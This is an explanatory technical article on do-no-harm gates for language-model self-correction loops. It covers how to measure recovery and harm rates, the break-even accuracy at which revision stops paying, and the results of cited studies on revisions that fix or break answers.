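# Do-no-harm gates for automated self-correction: rejecting a revision that scores worse than the original

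## What a do-no-harm gate is and how it fits into a revision loop

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can revise its own output, a process researchers call self-correction. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as refining a model's responses with a language model while the system is in use, possibly with help from outside tools or knowledge. The revised version is often better, but sometimes it is worse because the model changes a correct sum or loses a fact while tidying a sentence. A do-no-harm gate guards against this by scoring the output before and after the revision and keeping the original if the score has fallen.

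Someone who asks a chat assistant for a second attempt can read both versions and pick one, but an automated system usually returns only one. As Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, the system's policy determines which answer reaches the user.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a model writes a draft summary of a rental contract. A scorer then audits the draft and gives it an audit score, say 6 out of 10. The scorer can be almost anything that returns a number or a verdict, such as a program that checks arithmetic, a suite of software tests, a database lookup, a second language model, or the same model with a different prompt.

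A rule called the trigger then determines whether to revise the draft. Many triggers fire when the score is below a threshold; others fire on particular faults, or every time. If the trigger doesn't fire, the draft goes to the user and the loop ends. If it fires, the model makes one revision pass: it receives the contract, the draft and usually some feedback on what is wrong, and writes a revision. So far the loop matches the three stages that Kamoi and colleagues find in much of the literature: an initial response, feedback and refinement.

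A do-no-harm gate adds two steps to the revision loop. The scorer scores the revision on the same scale as the draft, then an acceptance rule compares the two scores and keeps one version. If the budget allows another pass, the kept version becomes the incumbent, and the next revision must score higher to replace it.

The trigger and the acceptance rule are easy to confuse because both may use the same score. *Guarded Repair for Harm-Aware Post-hoc Replacement of LLM Mathematical Reasoning* (Xia, 2026) keeps them separate in a system that repairs worked solutions to GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test items. The trigger fired on 508 items, and the repair model wrote up to three candidate solutions for each. The acceptance rule let a candidate replace the original in only 20 cases, and the system kept the original by default in all others. The trigger mostly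 affected how much computation the system used, while the acceptance rule determined which solutions it returned.

The system has to generate a revision before the gate can compare it with the draft, so rejecting the revision doesn't save the computation used to produce it. Zhang makes the same point: a rule based only on the draft can save that computation, but a rule that chooses between two finished answers cannot.

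### Three designs and one bad revision

Suppose the revision of the contract summary scores 5. The model has smoothed the prose and lost the notice period.

A design that always accepts revisions delivers the one that scored 5, whether or not anyone runs a second audit. Xu, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) test this policy, which they call "always accept", in *LLMRefine*, a method for improving translations, long answers and summaries. They note that it explores many possible versions but sometimes lowers quality.

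A threshold-only design compares each score with a fixed bar. If the bar is 7 and the draft scores 6, the model revises it. If the revision scores 5, the model revises again, starting from the worse text. The loop ends when a version reaches 7 or the revision budget runs out, and in the second case a simple implementation returns the last version. With a budget of one revision, the user gets the version that scored 5, because the loop never compares its score with the draft's. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes roughly this loop, which repeats a set number of times or until the verifier finds the quality satisfactory. If the bar were 5.5, the draft would pass at once and the user would get the version that scored 6, but only because of where the bar was set.

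The gate compares the revision's score of 5 with the original's 6, discards the revision and returns the original. The original may still be a poor summary, since the gate only prevents a lower-scoring revision from replacing it. If a second pass, again starting from the original, produces an 8, the gate accepts it. Xu and colleagues call this policy "greedy uphill", meaning that the loop accepts a candidate only if it scores higher than the current text, and otherwise samples another candidate from the same starting text. They also note that a loop that rejects every lower-scoring candidate may hardly search at all. It would discard a 5 that one more pass would have turned into a 9.

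Nothing prevents a builder from combining the last two designs, with a bar as the trigger and a comparison as the acceptance rule.

### What a revision can do to an answer

The scores of 6 and 5 are measurements and may be wrong. To tell whether a revision did harm, we need to know how good both versions actually are, which is easiest on tasks where an answer is plainly right or wrong. The original and the revision can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The gate's decision matters only in the two where one version is right and the other is wrong.

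| Draft → revision | Name | If the gate keeps the draft | If the gate accepts the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | | user gets a right answer | user gets a right answer |
| right → wrong | breakage | user gets a right answer | user gets a wrong answer (false acceptance) |
| wrong → right | fix | user gets a wrong answer (false rejection) | user gets a right answer |
| wrong → wrong | | user gets a wrong answer | user gets a wrong answer |

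False rejections are easy to overlook because the user receives the same answer they would have received without any revision. In Xia's logs, the first model got 58 GSM8K problems wrong. Of these, 25 received at least one correct candidate, and the acceptance rule let a correct candidate through for 17. The other eight stayed wrong even though a correct candidate was available.

Two rates describe the revision step itself, before any gate. The recovery rate is the number of fixes divided by the number of drafts that were wrong. The harm rate is the number of breakages divided by the number of drafts that were right. Zhang uses these definitions and derives from them the effect of accepting every revision:

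change in accuracy = (share of drafts wrong × recovery rate) − (share of drafts right × harm rate)

The effect of revision depends on the share of drafts that are already right, as well as on the recovery and harm rates. If revision repairs 30% of wrong drafts and damages 10% of right ones, a model that starts with 40 right answers out of 100 gains 18, loses 4, and ends at 54. At the same rates, a model that starts with 80 right answers gains 6, loses 8, and ends at 78. At 95 right answers out of 100, the recovery rate would have to be 19 times the harm rate to break even. A harm rate that looks negligible on a hard task can therefore outweigh the repairs on a task the model has nearly mastered.

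Breakage rates from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Xia and *Return or Revise?* (2026), a study of question answering over retrieved documents, both divide breakages by all problems rather than by the drafts that were right. The choice matters little when nearly every draft is right, but a great deal when few are. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Zhang counted 44 breakages on GSM8K, which is 19.1% of the 230 drafts that were right but only 3.3% of all 1,319. Terms also vary between papers. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026), a study of financial questions, reports a "damage rate" alongside its recovery rate.

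Summaries and translations usually vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so a breakage is a drop in quality, and somebody has to decide how large a drop counts.

### From Self-Refine to the gate

The loop became a common pattern with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which the same model writes a draft, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in their experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, which can be a score. It then returns the last refinement. Across seven tasks, the method improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, with especially large gains on tasks judged by preference, such as dialogue.

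Mathematics was the exception, with a gain of at most 0.2 points. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the model's failure to detect errors. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. They also found that when a task has several aspects, quality does not always rise from round to round, because one aspect can improve while another declines. For such tasks, they had the model score each aspect numerically and used the scores to help select an output, which is a step towards a gate.

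Later the same year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that accuracy fell when models corrected themselves without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of GSM8K problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often sound relevant, so a prompt to reconsider pushes the model towards one of them.

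They also questioned one of the gains reported in *Self-Refine*. The task was to write text that includes a long list of given concepts, but the original first prompt did not state this requirement clearly. With a better first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. They concluded that preventing such "mischanges" is the key to making self-correction work. This is roughly the purpose of a do-no-harm gate, though they did not propose one.

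The models in those experiments are now three years old, and the paper's title is stronger than later evidence supports. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed work up to May 2024 and found that self-correction works where reliable external feedback exists, but that no study had shown it working on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model alone. Zhang's 2026 tests of 29 open-weight models had mixed results, with accuracy falling after revision in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Revision can still do harm, but it is no longer safe to assume that revision without outside feedback lowers accuracy overall.

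The remedy has no settled name. Xia writes of "guarded acceptance" and conservative acceptance policies. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the term "evidence-gated acceptance". *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) uses "guarded repair", in which a set of fixed checks compares the patched answer with the draft and restores the draft if any check fails. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) use "do-no-harm gate" for a different device, a trust threshold that they apply before the model revises.

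### The audit score and the quality it stands for

Huang and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that shows how much a gate could help if its scorer were perfect. They gave the loop the correct answers, so it stopped as soon as the model's answer was right and could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the correct answers, its accuracy after two rounds was 74.7%. As the paper points out, a system that already has the correct answers has little reason to ask a model for them. In practice, a gate has to use a score that only approximates correctness.

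Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, treat the real state of a solution as hidden and a validator's score as a noisy observation of it. A controller uses the score to decide whether to commit, check further, try another branch, roll back or abstain. When a gate discards a revision, it is rolling back based on this noisy score.

A gate can guarantee only that a revision scores no worse than the original, not that it is no worse in fact. Xu and colleagues accordingly claim only that greedy uphill search does not make the output worse "according to the feedback model". Their feedback model was strong for its time, but its rankings of pairs of translations matched those of human raters, counting ties, on 60.1% of pairs for English to German and 53.5% for Chinese to English. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*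 also states that its acceptance check "is not a correctness oracle".

A gate that compares scores correctly can still choose the worse version if the scores are wrong. In the contract example, a scorer that rewards smooth prose and doesn't check for the notice period might give the revision that lost it a 7 instead of a 5. Because the original scored 6, the gate would deliver the damaged summary. If the revision had instead corrected a wrong deadline but come out a little longer, a scorer that penalises length might give it a 5, and the gate would keep the original with the wrong deadline.

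## Measuring what ungated revision fixes and breaks

Anyone building a gate first needs to find out how much damage there is to prevent. That means running the revision pass without a gate on cases with known right answers, marking each draft and each revision right or wrong, and counting the fixes and breakages. Over N cases,

change in accuracy = (fixes − breakages) / N

This is the formula from the previous section in counts instead of rates. Because it is only a tally, it holds exactly for the sample, whatever the model or task.

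### What the run has to record

Counting fixes and breakages requires pairing each revision with its own draft. Published evaluations often give only the accuracy before and after revision, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows how little can be inferred from those totals. For example, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revision, so breakages outnumbered fixes by eight. Nine drafts were wrong at the start, so the counts could range from no fixes and eight breakages to nine fixes and 17 breakages. If there were no fixes, even a perfect gate could only bring the score back to 191, and skipping revision would do the same for less money. If there were nine, a perfect gate would have raised the score to 200.

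The rates are also specific to the model, prompt, decoding settings and kind of input used in the revision step. Reitich had Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, revise 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their unit tests. Given only the task and the program, it broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the prompt also included material written by another model, Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%). If the deployed loop will pass critiques or retrieved documents to the model, the labelled run should include them.

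A labelled set can also mislead if its mix of cases differs from the real traffic, even if every label is right. In another of Reitich's experiments, Mistral solved arithmetic problems again after seeing Llama 3.2's solutions, and Reitich used the recovery and harm rates from some batches to predict accuracy in another. When all the batches had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems, the prediction was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When Reitich reweighted the test batch so that only one level of nesting counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

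A test of revision can also accidentally measure the gate instead. In one of Zhang's GSM8K runs, OLMo-3-7B acted as a verifier that could either keep or change its earlier answer. It had 533 right answers before revision and 533 after, with no fixes and no breakages. But the rule for applying the verdicts had kept the draft in 1,301 of the 1,319 cases, 869 times because the model explicitly chose to keep it and 432 times by default. The run therefore gives almost no information about how often OLMo-3-7B damages an answer that it actually rewrites.

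For a larger related model, Olmo-3.1-32B, Zhang scored the raw candidate answers separately. The drafts were correct 47.5% of the time, the raw candidates 26.8%, and the answers selected by the keep-or-change rule 48.6%. Part of the raw candidates' lower accuracy may come from answers in a format the parser couldn't read. Even so, measuring the harm rate of ungated revision requires scoring the raw candidates, before any rule chooses between them and the drafts.

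### The break-even condition

If A is the share of drafts that are right, the previous section's formula gives a gain whenever recovery rate × (1 − A) is greater than harm rate × A. Dividing both sides by harm rate × (1 − A) leaves

recovery rate / harm rate > A / (1 − A)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct drafts to incorrect ones. With 80 correct drafts and 20 incorrect ones, there are four drafts that revision could break for every one it could fix, so the recovery rate must be more than four times the harm rate for revision to raise accuracy.

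*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026; originally titled *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*) proposes running another round only while this condition holds. It calls the recovery rate the Error Correction Rate (ECR) and the harm rate the Error Introduction Rate (EIR). Reitich derived the same condition independently.

Solving for A gives the accuracy at which revision stops paying:

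break-even accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

For the rates in the previous section's example, 30% and 10%, this comes to 75%.

Liu and Meng describe repeated self-correction as a two-state Markov model, in which each answer is either correct or incorrect and moves between the two states at the two rates. If the rates stayed constant, the accuracy of a loop that accepted every revision would move towards the break-even accuracy and settle there, whether it started above or below. The rates probably change in practice, since a model is likely to fix its easiest errors first. Still, if a loop starts above its break-even accuracy, extra rounds are unlikely to recover the accuracy it loses.

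Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, competition problems from the MATH dataset, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy when they revised their answers. Of the other three, o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level. In these results, a harm rate of about 0.5% separated the models that could safely revise from the rest.

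The 0.5% limit on the harm rate is roughly what the break-even condition gives for a model that is already right 95% of the time and repairs about one in ten of its errors. It is not a general limit, since two of Zhang's runs, described below, gained accuracy with harm rates of 4.2% and 19.1%.

Liu and Meng also tested a remedy on GPT-4o-mini, which had a harm rate of 2% and lost 6.2 points. One round at that rate can lose at most two points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. A prompt that told the model to verify its answer first cut the harm rate to zero and turned the loss into a gain of 0.2 points. The gain was tiny because few fixes remained once the damage had stopped. A gate is limited in a similar way, since it can only preserve fixes the model has made.

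### Real counts on either side of break-even

Revision made little net difference in Zhang's run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K. It fixed 27 wrong drafts and broke 31 correct ones, so the number of correct answers fell from 1,220 to 1,216 out of 1,319.

recovery rate = 27 / 99 = 27.3%

harm rate = 31 / 1,220 = 2.5%

recovery rate / harm rate = 10.7

ratio needed = 1,220 / 99 = 12.3

The model fixed more than a quarter of its wrong answers but broke about one in 40 of its right ones, for a net loss of four right answers. A perfect gate would have kept all the fixes and blocked all the breakages, for a total of 1,247 right answers, or 94.5%.

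Revision broke 31 answers and fixed 27, a difference well within what chance would produce, so the run is better evidence that revision breaks even than that it does harm. Zhang also warns that the run capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and that 650 drafts and 546 revisions hit the cap before the model had finished. Some fixes may have happened only because the second attempt got further before the cut-off, and some breakages because it got less far. A different cap could change both counts, so a builder should measure with the one the deployed system will use.

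Zhang gives counts for six more runs. Two use BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and two use Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. In the table, the column just before the change in accuracy shows the ratio that the break-even condition requires.

| Model and task | Drafts right | Fixes | Breakages | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change (points) |
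|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 | 44 | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 213 | 49 | 26.5% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 1.8 | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 301 | 50 | 40.1% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 2.0 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 130 | 44 | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
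| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 96 | 40 | 20.7% | 1.4% | 14.6 | 6.1 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 | 159 | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27 | 31 | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected nearly the same share of its wrong answers on GSM8K and Corr2Cause, and it turned a larger share of its right answers wrong on Corr2Cause. It still gained 7.3 points on Corr2Cause and lost slightly on GSM8K, because it had 805 wrong drafts to correct on Corr2Cause and only 99 on GSM8K. The two Llama models each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller one was more than three times as likely to turn a right answer wrong, but it gained 25.5 points while the larger one lost accuracy.

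Zhang chose these runs to illustrate different patterns, so they don't indicate how often each pattern occurs. Zhang could recheck the item-by-item records for the OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus runs on GSM8K, but had only summary counts for the others.

### How common harm is

In Zhang's full panel, accuracy fell in 20 of 28 runs on BoolQ, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Zhang also gave 11 models the same BoolQ drafts with five different revision instructions, and average accuracy fell under all of them. It fell least with a neutral request to double-check, while instructions that pushed the model to switch its answer added more breakages than fixes.

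*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models do better on a second look without new information. Both gave an answer, then saw the task again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. The tasks were 709 four-choice questions about mathematical reasoning, 908 film reviews to rate from 1 to 10, and 250 questions about the timing of events.

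The crowdworkers, who had no special expertise, improved on average on all three tasks. Their accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 83.0% to 88.0%. None of the five models improved on all three tasks. The models' accuracy on the mathematics questions changed by between -1.4 and +0.5 points, and all five got worse at rating films. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared error, the average squared gap between its rating and the true one, rose from 1.59 to 2.06. The comparison on that task makes people look somewhat better than they were, since their average error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, which was still worse than four of the five models' first attempts.

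Part of the models' trouble came from the prompt, which asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer and so may have encouraged changes. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they found a specific error, they revised far less often and lost less accuracy, but still lost some.

Tao and colleagues also separated finding an error from repairing it. On the mathematics questions, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so their changes were far from random, yet accuracy barely moved. The researchers then told each model whether its first answer was right, without giving the correct answer. All five did better than they had on their own, by 1.1 to 7.4 points. The share of wrong answers they corrected ranged from 16.8% for Llama-3.1-405B to 41.3% for DeepSeek-R1, while guessing among the three remaining options would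 have corrected 33.3%. But every model kept at least 97% of its right answers. For the weaker models, most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, which is also the benefit a gate is meant to provide.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *REFINEBENCH* that unaided revision brought little improvement on longer, more open tasks. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and had GPT-4.1 mark each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. Over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Even the strongest models scored only around 30%. When the prompt listed the checklist items an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%.

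The guided feedback came from the same checklist used for marking, so it came close to showing the models the marking criteria. The result still shows that large models can usually make a repair once they know what to repair. The unaided result is harder to interpret. Fixes and breakages may have cancelled out, but with scores that low there was much more to fix than to break. A firm conclusion would need the counts, but the explanation seems at least as likely to be few fixes as many breakages, and in that case a gate would have had little damage to prevent.

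Other results are more favourable to revision. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports the two rates separately for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult question sets. With Chain-of-Verification, where the model writes and answers its own checking questions, it repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, which looks up outside evidence, it repaired 47.1% and damaged 4.5%. At these rates, repairs and damage cancel out when the original accuracy is about 84% for Chain-of-Verification and 91% for RARR. If the rates carried over to other tasks, both methods would be well worth running where the model is right 60% of the time but would do net harm where it is right 95% of the time.

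The worst rates come from code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) took 20 competitive-programming problems with 40 C++ submissions each, some correct and some not. They asked a model to find and fix bugs over up to 100 turns, without showing it any test results or its earlier changes. Hidden tests determined whether each version was correct. The table gives the rates when the model always picks the most likely next token.

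| Model and type of edit | Loop started from | Repair rate per turn | Damage rate per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one small edit | correct code | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | correct code | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | incorrect code | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one small edit | correct code | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | correct code | 1.6% | 9.9% |

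In the first row, the break-even accuracy is about 17%, so revision would lower the pass rate of almost any useful collection of programs. The third row is the only one in which the model repaired a larger share of the incorrect programs than it broke of the correct ones, and its break-even accuracy is still only 58%.

These are averages over every turn of a long loop, so they are not directly comparable with Zhang's single-pass rates. Later turns start from code that earlier turns have already altered, and in many loops the model repeatedly made a change and then undid it. Both models are also small. For a single pass, the 7.8% harm rate that Reitich measured on passing Python programs is probably the better guide. But the setting is realistic, since developers do ask models to look for bugs in code with no failing test. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026)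 similarly reports that, over repeated rounds, self-correction broke more answers than it fixed when revision depended on the model's own verification.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also prevented the damage by adjusting Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to make it less inclined to edit. This stopped the revision loop altogether, so every correct program survived but no incorrect program was repaired. A low harm rate therefore doesn't show that a method works well unless the recovery rate is reported with it.

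### Why stronger models need gates more

The table shows how fast the tolerable harm rate shrinks as a model improves.

| Drafts right | Ratio needed | Harm rate that cancels a 30% recovery rate | Harm rate that cancels a 100% recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 30% | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 3.3% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A model with 99% accuracy that fixed every error during revision would still end up less accurate if it also made slightly more than 1% of its correct answers wrong.

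Stronger models may also be worse at correcting their remaining errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) reports that a weaker model corrected 26.8% of its errors and a stronger one only 16.7%, and suggests that strong models make deeper errors. At 95% accuracy, breaking 0.9% of the correct answers is enough to cancel the gain from fixing 16.7% of the wrong ones. Zhang's counts show no such steady decline in correction as models get stronger, so the pattern may not hold in general.

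A stronger model may do less damage. In the first version of Liu and Meng's paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had a harm rate of about 0.2% and gained accuracy without a gate. At that rate, a perfect gate could add at most 0.2 points per round, and a real one could easily lose more than that by wrongly rejecting good revisions.

Gating matters for strong models mostly because it can determine whether revision helps at all. In Zhang's GSM8K runs, a perfect gate would have kept 44 right answers that Llama-3.1-8B lost in revision and 31 that Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost. But Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points even without a gate. Ungated revision had no measurable benefit for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which would have gained two points with the gate.

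Small harm rates are also hard to measure. If a builder sees no breakages among 300 correct drafts, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 1%. At 99% accuracy, that rate would cancel every possible fix, and a sample of that size would contain only about three wrong drafts, too few to estimate the recovery rate.

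## Designs that rely on a threshold and never compare the two versions

A threshold-only loop revises until a version passes the threshold or the retries run out, and it never checks whether a revision scored better than its draft. That check is often unnecessary, because passing the threshold can already imply a higher score than the draft's.

### When passing the bar implies an improvement

Suppose one bar on one score both triggers a revision and ends the loop. The loop revises a draft only if its score is below the bar, and it accepts a revision only if its score reaches the bar. For any revision that passes,

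draft's score < bar ≤ revision's score

A revision that passes the threshold must have outscored its draft and every earlier revision, since those all failed. A gate that compared the same scores would accept every such revision, so adding it would change nothing.

A revision that scores worse than its draft can still reach the user in three situations.

- **The retries run out and the loop returns its last attempt.** The bar is 7, the draft scores 6, and three revisions score 5, 6.5 and 4. Nothing passes, and the user gets the 4. With a gate, the loop could not end below 6. Returning the draft whenever the retries run out gives the same floor without any comparison, but it throws away the 6.5.
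- **Something other than the score triggered the revision.** A separate check finds that a summary scoring 9 has no date. The revision adds the date, drops a useful paragraph, and scores 7.2. It clears the bar of 7, so the loop returns a version that is 1.8 points worse. A loop that revises every draft once has the same weakness.
- **The pass mark is lower than the trigger.** The loop revises anything below 8 and accepts anything from 7 up. A draft at 7.8 comes back at 7.1 and passes. The loss can't be larger than the gap between the two bars. If the pass mark is the higher of the two, a passing revision has again outscored its draft.

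All of this concerns only the score, not qualities that the scorer ignores.

### RAIL Guard and the cost of passing

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested a loop with a single threshold. Their system scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy and accountability, and tries to improve any answer whose overall score is below 7.0. All three are affiliated with Responsible AI Labs, which offers the system.

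They collected 4,276 answers from four models and put the 426 that scored below 7.0 through three procedures, each with up to three attempts. Block-and-retry discards the answer and asks the model again without feedback. Self-repair shows the original model the evaluation and asks it to revise. Server-side rewriting sends the answer and the evaluation to a separate model tuned for safety. GPT-5.2 then rated the usefulness of each result from 1 to 5; the original answers had averaged 4.70.

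| Procedure | Reached the bar | Mean final score | Mean usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 6.72 | 4.74 |
| Self-repair with feedback | 60.3% | 6.71 | 4.78 |
| Server-side rewriting | 96.9% | 7.24 | 3.65 |

The difference between 96.9% and 49.1% can't be attributed to feedback alone, because the two procedures also use different models. The rewriting model is told to follow the same eight dimensions that the evaluator scores, which probably helps it pass. When both procedures used the original model, feedback raised the pass rate only from 49.1% to 60.3%.

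Server-side rewriting also made the answers 22.3% less useful on average. A gate that compared only overall scores would not have prevented this. About 413 rewrites reached the threshold, and each must have outscored its draft, so the gate would have accepted them all. It would have had to compare usefulness too. Verma and colleagues also report that attempts to improve the answers tended to lower their accountability scores, and catching that would have required comparing each dimension separately.

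A gate could have helped with the answers that never passed. After self-repair, 169 answers were still below the threshold, and 21 of those were worse than the original drafts (12.4% of the failures and about 5% of all answers sent for repair). A loop that returns its last attempt would deliver those 21 answers, while a gate would return the original drafts if their scores were higher.

Two-thirds of the 169 failures involved dimensions on which nearly every answer scores badly. Transparency, for example, fell short in 93.0% of all answers. When some kinds of output can't meet the threshold, the loop always uses up its retries on them, and the result it returns depends on the last attempt. Anyone using a threshold should first check how often good outputs meet it.

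### Splitting the trigger from the repair

A low score suggests that a draft is bad, but not that revision will improve it. A calibrated trigger uses measured rates to start a revision only when the expected benefit is positive. The chemistry study by Polat and colleagues shows which rates matter.

Their system has a language model answer questions about chemistry and materials, then checks factual claims in the answer against databases. If a claim such as a molecular formula disagrees with the database, the system gives the model the reference value and asks it to answer again. They measure errors only among claims where the model committed to a value that they could grade, both with and without correction. On those claims,

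e1 = e0(1 − rd·rp) + (1 − e0)·φ·ρ

The symbols mean:

- **e0**: the share of claims that are wrong before correction.
- **e1**: the share that are wrong after correction.
- **rd**: detection recall, the probability that the system flags a wrong claim and regenerates it.
- **rp**: repair success, the probability that a wrong claim becomes right once the system has flagged and regenerated it.
- **φ**: the false-positive rate, the probability that the system flags a right claim and regenerates it.
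- **ρ**: the break rate, the probability that regenerating a right claim makes it wrong.

A wrong claim becomes right only if the system detects it and the model then repairs it, so the recovery rate is rd·rp. All other wrong claims stay wrong, which gives the first term. A right claim becomes wrong only if the system flags it by mistake and the model then breaks it, so the harm rate is φ·ρ, which gives the second term. The identity is therefore the earlier formula for the change in accuracy, with each rate split into a trigger part and a revision part.

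For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured e0 = 0.22, rd = 0.82 and rp = 0.97. They treated the break term as negligible, which leaves

0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97) = 0.045

or 4.5%, against an observed error rate of about 4%. The match is a little less close than it looks. In a separate count of 444 pairs of prompt and model, correction fixed 86 and harmed 6. Those six harms would add about 1.4 percentage points to the prediction.

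The same trigger can help a weak model and harm a strong one. Suppose the trigger flags 80% of wrong claims and 5% of right ones, and the model then repairs 95% of the flagged wrong claims and breaks 20% of the flagged right ones. The table gives the result for 10,000 claims.

| Wrong before | Repaired | Broken | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,520 | 80 | 560 (5.6%) |
| 100 (1%) | 76 | 99 | 123 (1.23%) |
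| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 (1%) |

At these rates, correction does more harm than good when fewer than about 1.3% of the claims are wrong. If a model makes no errors, every flag is a false alarm, so correction can only make the output worse, however good the repairs are.

Polat and colleagues saw signs of this on 35 physical constants. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 got all of them right at first, but fell to 97.1% and 94.3% after correction. They lost one and two constants respectively, too few to be statistically significant. The large gains came from models with more initial errors, such as Qwen3-235B, whose error rate on molecular formulas fell from 46% to 1%.

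### Why a more sensitive trigger may not help

The chemistry system was usually limited more by missed errors than by failed repairs. Across claim types, it repaired 80% to 97% of the errors it flagged, but its detection recall, the share of errors it caught, ranged from 19% to 94%. Recall was lowest for formation energies, which measure how stable a compound is. For those claims, correction reduced the error rate from 31% to 24%, with 45 fixes and 18 harms among 369 prompt-model pairs.

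To catch more errors, Polat and colleagues added a trigger that fired when eight answers to the same question disagreed. It raised recall on formation energies to about 95% where the system could read the values, but the error rate didn't fall. For Claude Sonnet 5, the trigger also flagged 94% of the correct answers. It provided no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after regeneration.

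A trigger can also flag things that don't affect the answer. In 52 tasks, the model had to use a chemical fact to work out a final answer, such as a molar mass. The system flagged 58% of the responses, but 203 of the 205 flags the researchers audited had no bearing on the final answer. Regeneration made 8% of the correct answers wrong, and accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers also checked the final calculation and supplied the correct result, accuracy rose to 90%, with 19 answers corrected and 5 made wrong.

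In a control experiment, the models critiqued and revised their own answers with no tools or database. Accuracy did not improve on any kind of claim. On formation energies, the error rate rose from 31% to 38% because revision made 55 correct answers wrong and corrected 35 wrong ones. A gate would need a scorer that can tell these revisions apart to keep the 35 corrections and block the 55 new errors, and a system without the reference values may not have one.

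### The "Platt do-no-harm gate"

Polat and colleagues also built what they call a Platt do-no-harm gate to keep the system from regenerating answers that are probably right. The gate is part of the trigger because it acts before regeneration.

The system starts from a trust score s, the share of an answer's checkable claims that pass the database check. Platt scaling, a standard statistical method, converts this score into a probability of being right, σ(a·s + b), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and a and b are fitted constants. The system regenerates a claim only if the verifier has flagged it and this probability is below a threshold θ, which the researchers set using development data. An answer with one flagged claim and nine sound ones might therefore stay unchanged.

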